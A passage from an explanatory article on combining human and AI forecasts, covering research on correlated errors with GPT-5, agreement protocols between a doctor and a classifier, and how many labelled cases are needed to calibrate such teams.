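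When the AI's errors are positively correlated with the doctor's, the AI has to be more accurate, or the doctor less accurate, before the AI is certain to help. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, a cautious rule based on this theory beat the human alone only when the human's estimates were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a step towards automation, since the AI helps because the human is less accurate.

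They also extend the results to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule overrides the person's decision only if even a pessimistic reading of the AI's answer justifies doing so. Negatively correlated errors again make a gain possible, and for squared error the result doesn't require normal distributions.

### Tests with GPT-5 models

Byun and Wilder then checked how the errors of people and language models are related in two datasets. The first, ForecastBench, had 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 questions about time series and prediction markets. The second covered 43 survey experiments in social science, for which people and models had predicted the effect sizes. Byun and Wilder used OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first dataset and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the second.

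| | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between human and model errors | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Squared error, human forecasts as given | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| Squared error, human forecasts recalibrated | 0.154 | 0.0052 |
| Squared error, model | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| Squared error, cautious combination | 0.154 | 0.0051 |

The recalibrated forecasts are the best predictions that the researchers could make from the human forecasts alone. On ForecastBench, the combination with GPT-5 had 70% less error than the original human forecasts, but recalibration achieved all of that reduction without the model. Recalibration requires known outcomes, which a forecaster facing a new kind of question may not have.

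The ForecastBench figures need some caution. The original forecasts had a higher squared error than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give. A prompt that told GPT-5 to choose the opposite direction from typical forecasters cut its error from 0.451 to 0.216. The experts and the model may both have been badly wrong about these questions, but a mismatch between forecasts and outcomes in the data could also produce such numbers.

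A correlation of 0.963 between people's forecast errors and GPT-5's doesn't prove that they share information. If two forecasters independently say 40% or 60% at random for each of a series of coin flips, the gaps between their forecasts and the outcomes still correlate at 0.96, because each gap consists mostly of the outcome, which neither could have predicted. The performance of the cautious combination is better evidence of whether they do, and on ForecastBench it gained nothing.

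The researchers also tried to make the models' errors more useful by prompting them to predict and correct human errors, take a contrarian view, reason differently from people or from their own first attempt, or ignore background information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset turned the correlation negative. On the survey experiments, the contrarian prompt moved it from 0.216 to −0.338. That prompt also raised GPT-5-mini's squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the cautious combination's error fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. On ForecastBench, the prompt to directly correct human errors raised the correlation to 0.995.

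### Exchanging predictions until they agree

The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that each party states a probability only once. An older line of research lets the parties respond to each other. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians who share a correct prior must have the same probability if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. This holds even if their probabilities rest on different evidence. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such Bayesians will reach agreement by repeatedly announcing their current probabilities, provided that the number of possible situations is finite. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proved in 2005 that the number of messages they need for approximate agreement doesn't depend on how complicated their knowledge is.

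Suppose a doctor knows only a patient's age, and a classifier has only the scan, which has either a dense or a faint shadow. The table gives the number of scans in each group of 100 that show a tumour.

| | Dense shadow | Faint shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Under 50 | 30 | 70 |

For a patient over 50 with a dense shadow, the doctor starts at 50%, as she does for every patient. The classifier gives 60%, which it gives only for dense shadows, so she infers that the shadow is dense and moves to 90%. Her new figure shows that the patient is over 50, so the classifier also moves to 90% and the exchange ends.

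No rule that used only the opening estimates of 50% and 60% could have reached this answer, because a younger patient with a dense shadow gets the same two estimates but has a 30% chance of a tumour. Over all 400 scans, the average squared error falls from 0.25 for the doctor and 0.24 for the classifier to 0.15, the lowest possible with both pieces of information.

But agreement doesn't guarantee that the parties have used everything they know. Suppose the table instead had a tumour in every scan in the over-50 dense group and the under-50 faint group, and in no scan in the other two. Both parties would start at 50%, agree immediately and stop, although age and shadow together would determine whether each scan shows a tumour.

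The classical results also assume that both parties know the joint distribution, which is unknown here. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with one about the parties' track records. One case arrives each day. The parties exchange probabilities until they differ by at most ε, and then both see the true outcome. Each party must be *conversation-calibrated*, which means calibrated given the other's last message. For example, 90% of the patients must have a tumour on the days when the classifier gives 60% and the doctor responds with 90%.

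If both parties meet this condition over enough days, then on all but a share δ of the days they agree within

1 / (ε²δ)

rounds. On those days, their final probabilities have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. For agreement within 5 percentage points on 90% of days, the limit is 4,000 rounds. This is a worst case, and the exchange above took four messages, but it is no promise of a short consultation. If the parties exchange recommended actions, such as "biopsy", instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 200 rounds, with ε now measured in payoff.

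In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) strengthen the comparison by measuring the final probabilities against the best predictor, from a chosen class, that uses both parties' information. Each party must do as well as the best predictor based on its own information, for every pair of successive messages. The class must also satisfy a *weak learning* condition. If some predictor with the pooled information beats a constant guess, then some predictor with only one party's information must also beat it, even if only slightly. The table on which both parties start at 50% fails this condition.

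Weighted sums always satisfy it, so the exchange is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best weighted sum of everything the two parties know. That sum can be much less accurate than the rational benchmark. In the first table, the best weighted sum of age and shadow has a squared error of 0.24, the same as the classifier alone, although the exchange reached 0.15.

Collina and colleagues point out that interaction gets around the no-free-lunch theorem. It still requires data, because the parties learn what each other's messages mean by seeing the truth after every case. Software can enforce conversation calibration on any classifier, but not on the doctor. The radiologists in the previous section would probably have failed to meet this condition, since they often revised in the wrong direction after seeing the AI's prediction. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) tests exchanges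 of this kind between language-model agents, and also identifies conversation calibration as the condition for relying on another agent's probabilities.

### How many labelled cases are enough

A team needs fewer known outcomes the more the AI has to offer. For numerical estimates, the doctor has to find out whether the AI's estimates predict her errors, and in which direction. A correlation measured on n cases has a standard error of about 1/√n, and the square of the true correlation is the share of her squared error that the AI can remove. To expect a result two standard errors from zero, she therefore needs about

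n = 4 / (share of squared error the AI can remove).

In the tumour growth example, the AI that correlates 0.6 with the truth can remove 9 of the 64 points, or 14%, so about 30 cases are enough. The AI that correlates 0.4 can remove only 1 point, so she would need about 260. Byun and Wilder used 500 labelled cases in their simulations, which is more than enough by this standard.

For yes-or-no answers, she needs the truth mainly where the parties disagree. In the earlier example with both confidence reports, the whole gain came from following the doctor when only she was sure. The doctor was right in 75% of those disagreements, so in 16 of them with known outcomes, her expected score would be two standard errors above one half. About one scan in ten is of this kind, so a hospital would need both parties to read about 160 scans but would have to establish the truth for only 16. Even fewer cases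 would expose the problem in the no-free-lunch pool. If five scans that the doctor rated at 70% and the classifier at 20% all turned out to show tumours, most people would stop answering "clear". Ten labelled pictures were enough for Kerrigan and colleagues, but that number may not hold in general, because their formula assumed independent errors.

The labelled cases should also come from the same kind of task. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for human and model forecasts on all topics but one, then tested them on the topic they had left out. For survey experiments on immigration attitudes, the squared error was six times as high as with weights fitted to that topic. For experiments on framing (how the wording of an issue affects opinion), it was about the same. For ForecastBench questions about prices, the weights from other topics did better, perhaps because they came from more data. Byun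 and Wilder found no reliable way to predict which topics would transfer, so a team starting a new topic should check its weights against a few known outcomes there before relying on them.
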